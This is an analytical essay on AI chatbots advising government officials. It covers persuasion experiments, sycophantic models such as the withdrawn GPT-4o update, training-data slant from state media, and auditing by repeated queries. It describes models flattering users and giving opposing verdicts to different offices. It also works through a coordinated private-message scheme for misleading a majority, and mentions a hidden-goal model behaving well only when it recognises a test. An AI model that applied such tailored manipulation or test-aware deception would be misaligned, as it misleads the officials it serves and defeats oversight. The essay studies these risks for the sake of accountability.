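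*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an AI adviser can influence people without openly arguing a case. In the study, 299 American Democrats and Republicans each acted as a city's mayor and divided leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed a split, received an AI model's feedback and could ask it questions before deciding. Some unknowingly used a version with instructions that gave it a liberal or conservative slant.

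Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as citizens' safety for the conservative model and a more equitable society for the liberal one. Each piece of such advice may look sound on its own, which is what Dillingham and colleagues fear from a developer with a stake in the outcome. However, the experiment had no group that read the same slanted advice on paper, so it doesn't show that the conversation added anything.

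Even the neutral model sometimes changed people's opinions. When participants used it to learn about obscure topics that liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable towards them. They may have liked the law once they knew what it did, and an encyclopedia might have had the same effect. But officials make many decisions on subjects they know equally little about.

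In ordinary use, a model may be more likely to confirm what an official thinks than to change it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people received AI advice on tasks ranging from investing to public policy. The model tended to present its advice in a way that favoured each person's initial inclination.

### Whether people cross-examine the model

Conversation could also protect officials, because they can ask a chatbot for its evidence or for the best case against its recommendation. If they question AI as they question civil servants, they might be harder to mislead in a conversation than on a page.

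Participants in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues did some of this. When the task was to learn about an unfamiliar subject, 81% began by asking what it was, and many went on to ask for the arguments on each side. A few argued with the model. But when they had to settle a budget, 48% asked for the model's opinion and only 20% asked for facts. They seem to have treated it more like a colleague than a reference book when deciding. Officials who do the same would question the model least when making decisions, which is when questioning it matters most.

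About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that the bias influenced these people less than the others, but the sample was too small to rule out some protection. People who rated their knowledge of AI as above average were swayed a little less in some comparisons, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Asking a chatbot more questions may even make an official more likely to accept its claims, because each answer adds more claims from the same source, and the number of claims best predicts persuasion. The president's briefer refers hard questions to the analysts, who then have to defend the item, while a chatbot usually answers them itself. To test its answer, an official needs a source that the model didn't supply, such as the department's own specialist.

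### From survey participants to officials

None of these experiments recruited officials. A limited search found no experiment on whether conversation with AI persuades legislators, judges or policy staff, though some may exist. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an article by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions, but that article came out in early 2023, too soon to have tested today's chatbots. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) treats AI models as advisers to legislators and compares their output with official memoranda on Romanian bills, but it doesn't test how legislators respond. The Irish trial found that static Wikipedia pages influenced judges.

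Officials know more than the average survey participant, which should make them slightly harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who followed the news or cared about politics were no harder to influence. A Treasury tax specialist probably knows far more about tax than anyone in these samples, and may well be much harder to persuade. But a minister new to a department, or a junior official working on an unfamiliar subject, is in much the same position as the survey participants.

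Party loyalty probably protects politicians better. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party, even though they had no manifesto to defend. Most participants in these experiments gave their final answer straight after a one-sided conversation. A minister who wants to spend money will normally hear from the finance ministry before deciding, and one good rebuttal might undo a shift of a few points. A rebuttal is less likely on minor decisions that no other department contests, and on secret ones that few people know about.

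If a policy takes a year to settle, most of the effect of one conversation will have faded by then, but a minister may have to decide the same afternoon. Officials who use a chatbot daily will also have hundreds of conversations with it in a year. The most worrying possibility in the trusted-adviser story is that repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test.

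In one respect, these experiments may understate the effect on officials. In both papers, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many members of the public would spend so long discussing politics with an AI unless they were paid. Officials are paid to think about policy, and Germany's Wildberger often spends much longer than that with chatbots.

A government could find out more fairly easily by running a trial like the British one in twelve departments, which measured how many minutes AI saved. Half the policy staff would get a model's advice as a written note, the other half would discuss the same question with the model, and researchers would compare what the two groups recommend.

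## Whether advice fitted to each official changes the effect

An AI model that gives every official a different answer is less of a shared source than a newspaper. If the finance minister and the health minister ask about the same hospital programme and get different advice, they are less likely to make the same mistake. But tailored advice also gets less scrutiny, because a private answer usually has one reader, while thousands of people read a newspaper column and any of them can object to it. If a model were steering the ministers towards approving the programme, it could give each a different reason, and neither would know what the other had been told.

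Economists have worked out how much an adviser can gain by deliberately tailoring its advice to each person, at least when those people are perfectly rational. Most of the evidence on real chatbots concerns models that fit their answers to the user without a plan.

### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far one person can influence another just by choosing what information to produce. In its example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and would convict the 30% who are guilty if every case were fully investigated.

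The prosecutor can do better by designing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows that only half of these 60 people are guilty, but that just meets her standard, so she convicts them all.

The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The prosecutor can't lie about the result, and influences her only by deciding which tests to run and which witnesses to call, much as an adviser decides which studies to look up. This influence is limited because the judge's beliefs have to be right on average. She can't think 50% of the defendants in a group are guilty if the true share is lower, so the prosecutor can never get more than 60 convictions.

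### Three officials and a vote

An adviser to several decision-makers can send one public signal, which everyone sees, or private signals, each seen only by its recipient. Kerman and Tenev (2022), in *Persuading Communicating Voters*, give an example with a chief executive and a board of three. The example applies equally to three officials who decide by majority whether to approve a proposal.

In a hypothetical set of twelve proposals, four are good and eight are bad, so each has a one-in-three chance of being good. Each official votes for a proposal if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, and the adviser wants every proposal approved.

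If the adviser has to speak publicly, it does best by recommending the four good proposals and four of the bad ones. The officials know that half of the recommended proposals are bad, which is the most they will accept, so eight of the twelve pass. If the adviser recommended a fifth bad one, the officials would stop following its recommendations.

Advising each official privately, the adviser tells all three to approve each good proposal. For six of the eight bad ones, it tells two officials, picked at random each time, to approve and the third to reject. It tells everyone to reject the last two. Each official now hears "approve" for the four good proposals and, on average, four of the bad ones, so the recommendation is as reliable as before and each official follows it. But ten of the twelve proposals pass, which raises the adviser's chance of success from 2/3 to 5/6.

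Private messages get more bad proposals passed because they give bad advice only to as many officials as are needed. Each of the three officials will tolerate four bad recommendations, which makes twelve in total. A public message uses three of these on every bad proposal, although two votes are enough to pass it. Private messages use only two per proposal, so the same twelve recommendations pass six bad proposals instead of four.

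The general formula comes from Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*. If a proposal needs k votes out of n, and its chance of being good is p, private messages can get it approved with probability p(n + k)/k, or with certainty where that comes to more than 1. The best public message achieves 2p, however many officials there are. With p at one third, this gives:

| Officials and votes needed | Best public message | Best private messages |
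|---|---|---|
| 3 officials, 2 votes | 67% | 83% |
| 11 officials, 6 votes | 67% | 94% |
| 51 officials, 26 votes | 67% | 99% |
| Any number, unanimous | 67% | 67% |

Large bodies that decide by simple majority are therefore the most exposed to misleading advice fitted to each official. Requiring unanimity eliminates the adviser's gain from fitting its advice, because it then has to mislead every official about every bad proposal.

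Advising officials privately does not by itself make the advice more persuasive than a public message. Kerman and colleagues imagine a government that wants a committee of three to ban cars on certain days, where the ban has a 30% chance of being beneficial. A public message gets the ban passed 60% of the time. Three biased researchers who each report to one member without coordinating get it passed about 58% of the time, while coordinated private messages get it passed 75% of the time. In one coordinated scheme, the government hires an honest economist, who reports to one randomly chosen member, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. Members take the advice seriously because it might come from the honest economist. When the ban is harmful, the partisan still recommends it nine times out of fourteen, and the two members who hear this outvote the third. The rest of the time, both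 economists advise rejecting it.

Salcedo (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Persuading part of an audience*, using a model of cheap talk, in which the sender isn't bound to any announced policy. In this model, the sender can become more credible by telling some people the truth while lying to others.

### It depends what the adviser wants

An adviser that needs a bare majority gains by dividing the officials, but other aims call for different methods. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a sender trying to get a group to adopt a product. When each additional adopter is worth more to the sender the more adopters it already has, the sender does best by making its positive recommendations coincide as much as possible. If the officials are all alike, this is more or less a public announcement.

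The officials may also make separate decisions, such as whether to run a programme in their own region. Kamenica (2019) explains in a review of this research, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, that an adviser who adds up the results across officials can then treat each one as a separate problem. The adviser gains nothing by coordinating its messages, but may gain by tailoring them. Suppose the programme again has a one-in-three chance of being good. One official will adopt it if it is at least 50% likely to be good, while a more cautious colleague needs to be two-thirds sure. With separate messages, the adviser can win over the first official two-thirds of the time and the cautious one half the time. With a single public message, an adviser that values both equally does best by meeting the cautious official's standard, which wins over both half the time.

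Advice fitted to each official's standard is closer to what people usually mean by personalization, and to the fear that a developer will tilt thousands of unconnected decisions. Fitting the advice increases its effect modestly, and not at all if the officials all have the same standard. Most of the developer's power to tilt decisions would come from reaching so many officials.

### What happens when officials compare notes

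The scheme for three officials fails if they show each other their messages. Good proposals always produce three recommendations to approve, so the officials can infer from a split that a proposal is bad. If the adviser doesn't change its approach, only the four good proposals pass when all three officials compare messages, and six pass when just two do. An adviser that wrongly expects secrecy therefore does worse than if it had advised publicly, which would have got eight proposals passed. If it knows that two officials will compare messages, it can do no better than return to the public message.

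Officials could notice this without reading each other's chats. In the example, a colleague who says "I'm voting against" would reveal it, and cabinets normally talk before they decide. Real disagreement is much harder to interpret. Ministers with different budgets and voters disagree even about good proposals, and an adviser could hide a deliberate split among these ordinary disagreements.

Officials may also share too little of their advice to limit the adviser. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that overlap between people's sources limits the adviser only when one person sees everything that another sees. If four officials in a ring each swap messages with their two neighbours, everyone sees three of the four messages, but nobody sees everything that another official sees. In theory, the adviser can still do as well as if the officials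 had never spoken.

The adviser does this through secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a message into pieces that mean nothing until the right ones are combined. No minister would act on advice that looked like half of a code, so the practical risk is probably smaller than the proof implies. The proof is useful because it shows which kind of sharing is certain to constrain the adviser. One person who reads everyone's advice in full, as a cabinet secretary might, constrains it more than a lot of partial sharing among officials does. Kerman and Tenev likewise found that the adviser can't get its full gain when one member of the group is connected to all the others, though it sometimes can when the members form a line or a ring. In certain networks, adding a connection even helps the adviser.

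### How well a chatbot fits the theory

These results assume that each official knows how often the adviser recommends good and bad proposals, and that each official votes according to their own belief about the proposal.

The voting assumption matters because officials who consider how others were advised may not follow their own advice. In the example with three officials, someone told to approve could reason, "If the proposal is good, my two colleagues have also been told to approve, and it will pass without me. My vote matters only if one of them was told to reject, and then the proposal is bad." That official should vote against. Kerman and colleagues show that an adviser facing officials who reason this way must ensure that no single vote is ever decisive. With three officials, it must then mislead all three, so its success rate falls to 67%, the same as with public advice. With eleven,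 it can mislead seven instead of six, and its success rate falls from 94% to about 86%. Few officials reason like this about their chatbot, so the higher figures are probably the better guide.

The assumption about policy matters more. The theory needs an adviser that settles its policy before it learns the facts of the case. This is hard to believe of a human adviser, but it fits an AI model very well, because a developer fixes the model's weights and standing instructions before the official types anything. However, officials don't know what policy those weights amount to. The judge in the courtroom example limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions because she knows how the investigation works. If she simply trusted the investigation, the prosecutor could get all 100. So the percentages in the table are the most an adviser could get from people who understand its policy, and it could get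 more from people who trust it too much.

The scheme is also hard to carry out. The model has to identify bad proposals, recognise which official it is talking to, and make separate conversations fit together. Fitting the conversations together is easier than it sounds, because copies of one model wouldn't need to exchange messages if they all followed the same rule, such as using the name of the bill to pick which official to tell the truth. None of the tests described below found a chatbot doing anything like this, and a model with no goal would have no reason to do it.

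### Tailoring with no plan behind it

AlgorithmWatch's test with the two German politicians' offices shows how private messages can diverge without any strategy. In a single response, the model said the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports" strong rules when writing to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and caution when writing to that of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. An imaginary policy analyst had given the model both emails and asked it to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Both offices had said they wanted to be evidence-based and to acknowledge uncertainties.

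The contradiction is partly excusable because the offices asked different questions. Esken's asked about big companies entrenching their power, and Merz's asked about the cost of compliance. Strict rules could well reduce entrenchment and raise compliance costs. A tactful human analyst might have stressed different findings to each office, but would probably have been unwilling to give opposite verdicts on the balance of evidence. The analyst who sent the prompt would have seen both replies and could have spotted the contradiction, but each office would have seen only one.

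The test doesn't show how common this is. AlgorithmWatch used other language models to help assess the answers in its small-scale tests. It doesn't report how many times it ran this test. The reversal didn't always occur, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the user was asking it to support a particular assumption.

Sycophancy is a likely explanation for such reversals. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models partly on those ratings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and the donation study by Maier and colleagues both found signs of sycophancy.

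In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model far too agreeable. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) recounts that OpenAI blamed changes to its training signals, in particular a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. OpenAI also admitted that it had no specific test for this fault before release. The essay warns that a government adviser trained this way could slowly learn to seek its users' approval instead of giving them objective counsel.

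Ministers have always had flatterers, but it is new for a supplier to be able to make the advice they all receive more flattering within a week by changing a setting. OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that made its model flatter users, because the flattery was obvious and members of the public were using the same model. If officials had been the only users, they might have put up with it for longer. A milder version would also be much harder to notice.

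### Whether flattery makes errors more or less alike

A sycophantic model agrees with every official, so officials with different views get different advice. It tells an official who favours a tax that the tax is sound, and one who opposes it that the tax is risky. This should keep them from making the same mistakes, and the earlier worked example shows how much difference that could make.

In that example, officials' own errors correlated at 0.2, and each official gave half the weight to an equally accurate model. This raised the error variance of the group's average from 0.20 without AI to 0.30. Now suppose the model flatters officials, so that two-thirds of its answer repeats the official's own estimate and only one-third is the model's own. Officials who still give the answer half the weight are then giving the model's own estimate only one-sixth. This happens to offset their overreliance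 on the model, and the group's error variance falls to 0.17, the lowest possible in that example.

This makes each official less accurate, with an error variance of 0.72 instead of 0.50. They will also be too confident, because they think a second adviser has agreed with them when it mostly repeated their own view. Confident officials are less likely to change their minds when they meet, so a group may be unable to use the variety of views that flattery preserved.

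The effect is different if the model flatters someone other than the person typing. Some guidance for civil servants recommends telling the chatbot which minister a paper is for. If ten officials name the same minister, and the model favours the views it predicts that minister holds, all ten papers will lean the same way. The minister will then read ten apparently separate analyses that support the view he or she already held. Some civil servants slant papers towards a minister's view without AI. Others would have resisted doing so, but they may not realise that naming the minister has affected the evidence the model gave them.

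Officials' errors therefore become less alike when advice is tailored to each official, and more alike when it is tailored to the superior they share. Which effect matters more in practice depends on what officials put in their prompts, and governments have released very few of those.

### How much more persuasive tailored messages are

If a model did set out to persuade, experiments suggest that knowing its audience would help only a little. In the British studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model personal information about the participant increased persuasion much less than changing its training or instructing it to use facts and evidence. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 tailor some messages to each person's traits and beliefs, and found no good evidence that these worked better than one generic message.

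One reason may be that the personal details were not very useful. It is hard to predict which argument on immigration will move someone just from knowing that they are a 45-year-old Democrat, and a fact about immigration that persuades one person will also persuade nearly everybody else. The budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues is consistent with this, since a model with a fixed conservative slant moved Democrats who had good reason to resist it.

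An official's chatbot could have far more information about its user than the models in these studies had. It may have the official's drafts, the minister's past decisions and notes from a year of conversations. Like a good private secretary, it could learn that one official always asks about cost and another about legal risk. It is unknown whether this would make the chatbot much more persuasive, and these studies can't settle the question because their models had only a few lines of personal data about strangers.

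The small effects in these experiments are also not evidence against the voting scheme. The experiments measured whether a message works better on a person when its author knows something about them. In the example with three officials, the private recommendation persuades each of them exactly as well as the public one did. The adviser gains because it controls who hears what, and testing people one at a time can't detect that. A test of the scheme would need to have each member of a group talk separately to the same model, have the groups vote, and let some of them compare their advice before voting.

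### Lobbyists and private secretaries

Human advisers routinely tailor their advice to each official. A lobbyist for a battery factory talks about jobs to the legislator whose district would get the factory, and about emissions to the legislator who cares about the climate. This isn't dishonest if both claims are true. Officials expect it, and they know who is paying the lobbyist.

To run something like the three-official scheme, a lobby's staff would have to agree on who tells what to whom. A small team can do this for a committee of three, but a legislature of several hundred requires meetings, shared notes and many staff who know that the firm is telling different members different things, any of whom can leak it. The Iraqi National Congress ran a campaign of roughly this kind through officials and reporters, and its own letter listing the results ended up in the newspapers. American lobbyists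 must also file public reports on the issues they work on and the parts of government they contact. Without coordination, lobbyists are like the three separate researchers in the car-ban example, who did no better than a public announcement.

Officials also hear from rival lobbyists. In the economists' models, competition between advisers usually reveals more of the truth, but Kamenica's review notes an exception. When advisers speak in turn, adding one in the middle or at the end can leave the listener strictly less informed, though adding one at the start cannot. Many officials consult a chatbot at the end, to sum up what everyone else has told them.

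A single model that advises hundreds of officials has no staff to leak its plans and nobody to coordinate with, so it is the only adviser that could easily carry out the coordinated scheme. But officials can check its answers, and AlgorithmWatch supports advising them to try several prompts for the same task. An official who sent the model the email from Esken's office and then the one from Merz's might have seen the verdict change within about a minute.

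## Whether officials can see where the advice comes from

An official who knows that a paper comes from a defence contractor can allow for the contractor's interest. One who knows that four colleagues used the same chatbot won't treat their agreement as four independent opinions. But officials often lack the information to make either correction.

Advice can be opaque in three ways. Officials may not know which document, witness or data a claim came from. They may not know why the source chose that claim over others and framed it as it did. Or they may not know what the same source told other officials.

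Officials have a good idea what their colleagues have read in a newspaper, because everyone gets the same text. The byline names the reporter, though the reporter's sources may be anonymous. Editors rarely explain why they ran one story and dropped another, but readers can compare the paper with its rivals and usually know its leanings. If a minister asks where a claim came from, their private secretary can explain, but other ministers don't hear the conversation.

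A chatbot that searches the web may cite the pages it used, which the official can open. But part of the answer usually comes from training, and the model has no record of what it learned from which document. The official also can't normally see the chatbot's standing instructions, the pages that the search left out, or other people's conversations with it. AlgorithmWatch points out that the British government's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI outputs, which they can do only if they can identify what AI contributed. Someone reading a colleague's memo often can't tell which parts came from AI.

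### What intelligence analysts have to disclose

Intelligence assessments are the closest comparison, because most of their readers can't see the underlying reports either. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq estimate prompted Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that someone check the quality of intelligence analysis. The agencies' rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current version in 2015.

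The directive tells analysts to describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motives and possible bias. It also strongly encourages them to summarise the evidence as a whole and explain which sources matter most to the main judgements. Readers of the Iraq estimate would have learned from such a summary that the claim about mobile plants rested almost entirely on one man.

Other rules concern selection and framing. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier analysis. They must use fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" always means 55% to 80%. They may not shape an assessment to suit a particular audience or policy, which would rule out the opposite verdicts a model gave the two German politicians' offices. They must also tell readers when two agencies disagree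 significantly.

Each agency reviews its own work against these standards, the director's office reports its findings to Congress, and an ombudsman hears analysts' complaints in confidence. These checks don't guarantee that analysts comply. The National Intelligence University describes applying the directive as "a struggle", because the directive never defined levels of confidence and agencies used the term inconsistently.

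A department could copy these rules into a chatbot's standing instructions, and the answers would probably look more like intelligence assessments, but the likeness would be partly superficial. An analyst who writes "high confidence" can show a reviewer the reports behind the judgement. A model that relies on its training generally can't, and any source it offers may be one it found afterwards or made up.

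### State media in the training data

A chatbot can repeat a government's message without the user or the developer knowing. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this can happen, mainly with Chinese state media (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for word sequences from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

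More than 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, overlapped substantially with the state's articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other sites.

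Companies don't publish the full contents of their training data, so the researchers checked commercial models for traces of the articles. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state media phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data.

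To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a smaller effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

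This experiment is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much such news has shifted ChatGPT's. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text, and a commercial developer would mix the articles into a far larger collection. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their method resembles commercial training.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into one language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time on questions that weren't about China. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but UC San Diego's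 *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the results also hold for the latest models.

The researchers also examined 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the rest in many other ways.

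A British official who asks questions in English is probably less exposed to this effect than one who asks in the language of a country with a controlled press, although the extra training of Llama 2 also affected its English answers. Officials in such a country might consult an American chatbot for an outside view of their government's record and get a version of what their own newspapers print.

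### How this differs from a planted story

Governments planted news stories long before chatbots existed. Waight and colleagues worry that models "launder" state messages into apparently objective information. Many of the scripted Chinese articles were already planted stories, since they ran in commercial newspapers as well as party ones. Readers of those papers couldn't easily tell who had written the articles either.

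A planted story has a date and a newspaper's name, and a suspicious reader can look for the same wording in other papers. A model that has learned from thousands of such stories can express the same view in new words, so the official has no article to look up. The developer cannot simply issue a correction either, because it is hard to remove the influence of particular training documents without damaging the model. In the Iraq case, the agencies knew which reports came from the discredited major, even though they failed to withdraw them.

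In other respects, a planted story is more dangerous than influence through training. A single article can put one false claim in front of officials in the week before a vote. Waight and colleagues expect influence through training to work best with a large volume of consistently worded text, in a language with little other material. Their experiments measured how favourable a model's answers were to a government, not whether it would repeat a specific falsehood. Training would be a slow and imprecise way to convince a foreign minister of a particular claim, such as that Iraq had mobile weapons plants.

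Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, said the findings are not evidence that these governments control their media to influence chatbots, or that AI companies set out to please them. But she expects powerful groups to think more strategically about what they put online. A secret campaign to influence chatbots through online material would give a shared AI adviser a slant that no official or developer had chosen.

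### One policy, several readings

Two chatbots can read the same document and disagree about what is important in it. Carvão, Adler and colleagues tested this in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), using a Biden administration rule on which countries could have access to the most powerful American AI systems. The Trump administration later revoked the rule. When asked simply what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security policy.

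The researchers then gave each model a detailed checklist like one a policy analyst would use. ChatGPT and Claude picked out the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits. Grok still treated the rule mainly as an export control document and missed the provisions on safety and oversight. An official who asked only the simple question would have had no reason to think the choice of chatbot mattered.

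The wider study used 91 model policies and then another 883 documents on AI governance. The models had to divide weight among five subjects, including national security, civil rights and competition. Grok gave one subject more than 80% of the weight in over a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify a policy as having several goals. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi were closer to Grok.

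This doesn't prove that Grok was wrong, because a good summary also requires deciding what matters most. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) accept in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, the paper behind the article, that every method of policy analysis, including their own, contains value judgements. They also can't tell whether the differences came from training, hidden instructions or product design, and an update could change those differences. But the pattern held across both sets of documents, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

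The differences are a small advantage for a government that uses several suppliers, because its officials may notice different things in the same bill. A department with only one supplier doesn't get this advantage, and its staff may not know what their chatbot tends to leave out. Regular readers of a newspaper learn over the years which subjects it emphasizes, but a chatbot's emphasis can change with the next version.

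### Access to officials' prompts

If outsiders could read officials' conversations with chatbots, they could see whether different departments had received the same advice. The British government has released a few of these conversations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused one request for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, because separating official from private use would have cost more than the law requires a department to spend. It suggested a narrower wording, and when someone used it, the department released his official prompts and the answers in March 2025, as DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records.

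Three days later, somebody asked for the prompts that four other ministers in the department had given ChatGPT or any other generative AI system, and the answers they had received. DSIT's *Response* (2025) confirmed that the department held relevant information but refused the request as "vexatious". Under British law, a request can be vexatious because of the work it would cause, whatever the requester's motives. The department argued that it had found a large amount of material with exempt information scattered through it.

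In another reply the same day, also titled *Response* (2025), DSIT said that ministers other than Kyle had not used ChatGPT officially. Both replies could be true, since the refused request also covered other AI tools. But the refusal describes some of the material as unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, which the request hadn't mentioned, so it is unclear what the department had found.

The law is clearer than these replies suggest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information, and its guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that the law covers both the prompts staff write for work and the answers. If the tool keeps past conversations, the department has to search it. The ICO's announcement, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026), adds that the guidance creates no new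 requirements. However, a department whose chatbot doesn't save conversations may have nothing to search.

Governments have always kept much of the advice to ministers secret, often for good reasons. A chatbot may even improve on this, because it can leave a complete transcript, while a corridor conversation between a minister and a special adviser leaves no record. Whether the transcript helps depends on who may read it. An auditor or a cabinet secretary with access could spot copied advice without every minister's half-formed thoughts becoming public.

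### Whether failures become harder to see

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that AI could make a government's failures less visible even if it doesn't make them less common. Niu compares this with imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on others to sort and draft the documents they saw. After a rebellion in the Tang dynasty, emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports first and delay others, and so to influence which problems the emperor treated as urgent.

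Niu thinks AI models can end up in a similar position when they choose which documents an official sees, summarise them and draft the decision. Officials will tend to approve a polished draft if doing so is much easier than checking the record. A smooth process may also deal with complaints internally, so fewer become scandals that force ministers to act.

The argument is plausible, but Niu's data don't show that it is true. In the statistical test, which uses 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, when a country scored higher on a United Nations index of online public services, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. The index measures how much government business people can do online, not whether officials take advice from AI. The main estimate also misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second version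 of the test meets it, but covers only six countries.

Niu accepts that the data can't rule out a more benign explanation, that well-run digital governments have fewer failures. As a counterexample, Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove they didn't owe it. The harm built up for a long time before a Royal Commission investigated. Robodebt shows that an automated system can hide a failure from the people in charge, but it wasn't a chatbot and didn't advise ministers. Advice can also hide its weaknesses without AI, as the President's Daily Brief did with the evidence on Iraq.

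Niu proposes that, for important decisions, the system keep a list of the documents its search found but didn't use, with a reason for each exclusion. This would be useful even if the theory is wrong, because an auditor could check whether the system regularly left out, say, court rulings against the government. The auditor wouldn't need access to the model's weights. Few newspapers or private offices keep a comparable record of what they reject.

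### Asking the same question thousands of times

People who are less worried about opacity reply that outsiders can learn how a model behaves without seeing inside it. A tester writes a question that an official might ask and a second version that differs in one detail, such as the minister's party. The tester runs each version many times, because the answers vary at random, and compares the results. If the recommendations differ by more than chance would explain, the detail affected them.

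Testers can find very small slants in a model's advice by asking the same question many times. Suppose a model recommends a tax in 50% of its answers to one party's ministers and 55% of its answers to another's. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, asking about 1,600 times for each party gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A gap of one percentage point takes about 39,000 times for each. A computer can send a model that many short questions, but a human adviser would notice the repetition.

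Researchers run similar tests on people, for example by sending employers identical CVs under different names. But each employer sees only a CV or two, so the results describe employers in general. Nobody can rerun the president's morning briefing with a different president and compare what the briefer emphasised, but a tester can do almost exactly that with a model.

Repeated testing also gives officials some idea of what the model may have told others. A finance official can't read the health minister's chats, but can put the health minister's likely question to the same model. Waight and colleagues used this method, without the developers' help, to compare thousands of answers in different languages. They found a slant that an official who always used one language would probably never notice.

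This is a strong reply, because testing makes a model easier to examine than almost any human adviser. But a tester has to guess which details matter. AlgorithmWatch found that models sometimes mark down an argument when it comes from an unexpected organisation, and it found this only because it had thought to vary the organisation. A realistic prompt might contain 20 details with two possible values each, which makes over a million combinations.

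A difference between two answers also doesn't show which one is right. Waight and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating their comparison of countries, using Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the pattern remained. But if a model gives every official the same bad advice, comparing its answers won't reveal the fault. The tester needs an independent way to know the right answer, such as later events or an expert's own work. A model with a hidden goal might also behave well whenever it recognises a test.

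### What testers need, and who has it

How much a test reveals depends on how closely the tester can reproduce what officials use.

| What the tester wants to examine | What this requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers of a commercial model | A paid connection to the developer's service | Almost anyone, on the developer's terms |
| The effect of further training | The model's weights | Anyone for models such as Llama, otherwise the developer |
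| The answers of a department's own tool | Permission to query it, with its standing instructions and documents | The department and its suppliers |
| The questions officials really ask | Saved prompts | The department, and occasionally the public |
| What the model learned from | The training data | The developer |

Outsiders can therefore test the underlying model fairly well, but they can't test the advice that a particular official received. AlgorithmWatch queried models automatically through the companies' APIs, but it had to invent prompts that officials might write. It would like to repeat the work with real ones.

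Departments and their suppliers could run much better tests, but a bad result would embarrass both. An audit office or parliamentary body with the right to query the department's own tool would have less reason to ignore one. It could report how the answers changed without publishing secret prompts.

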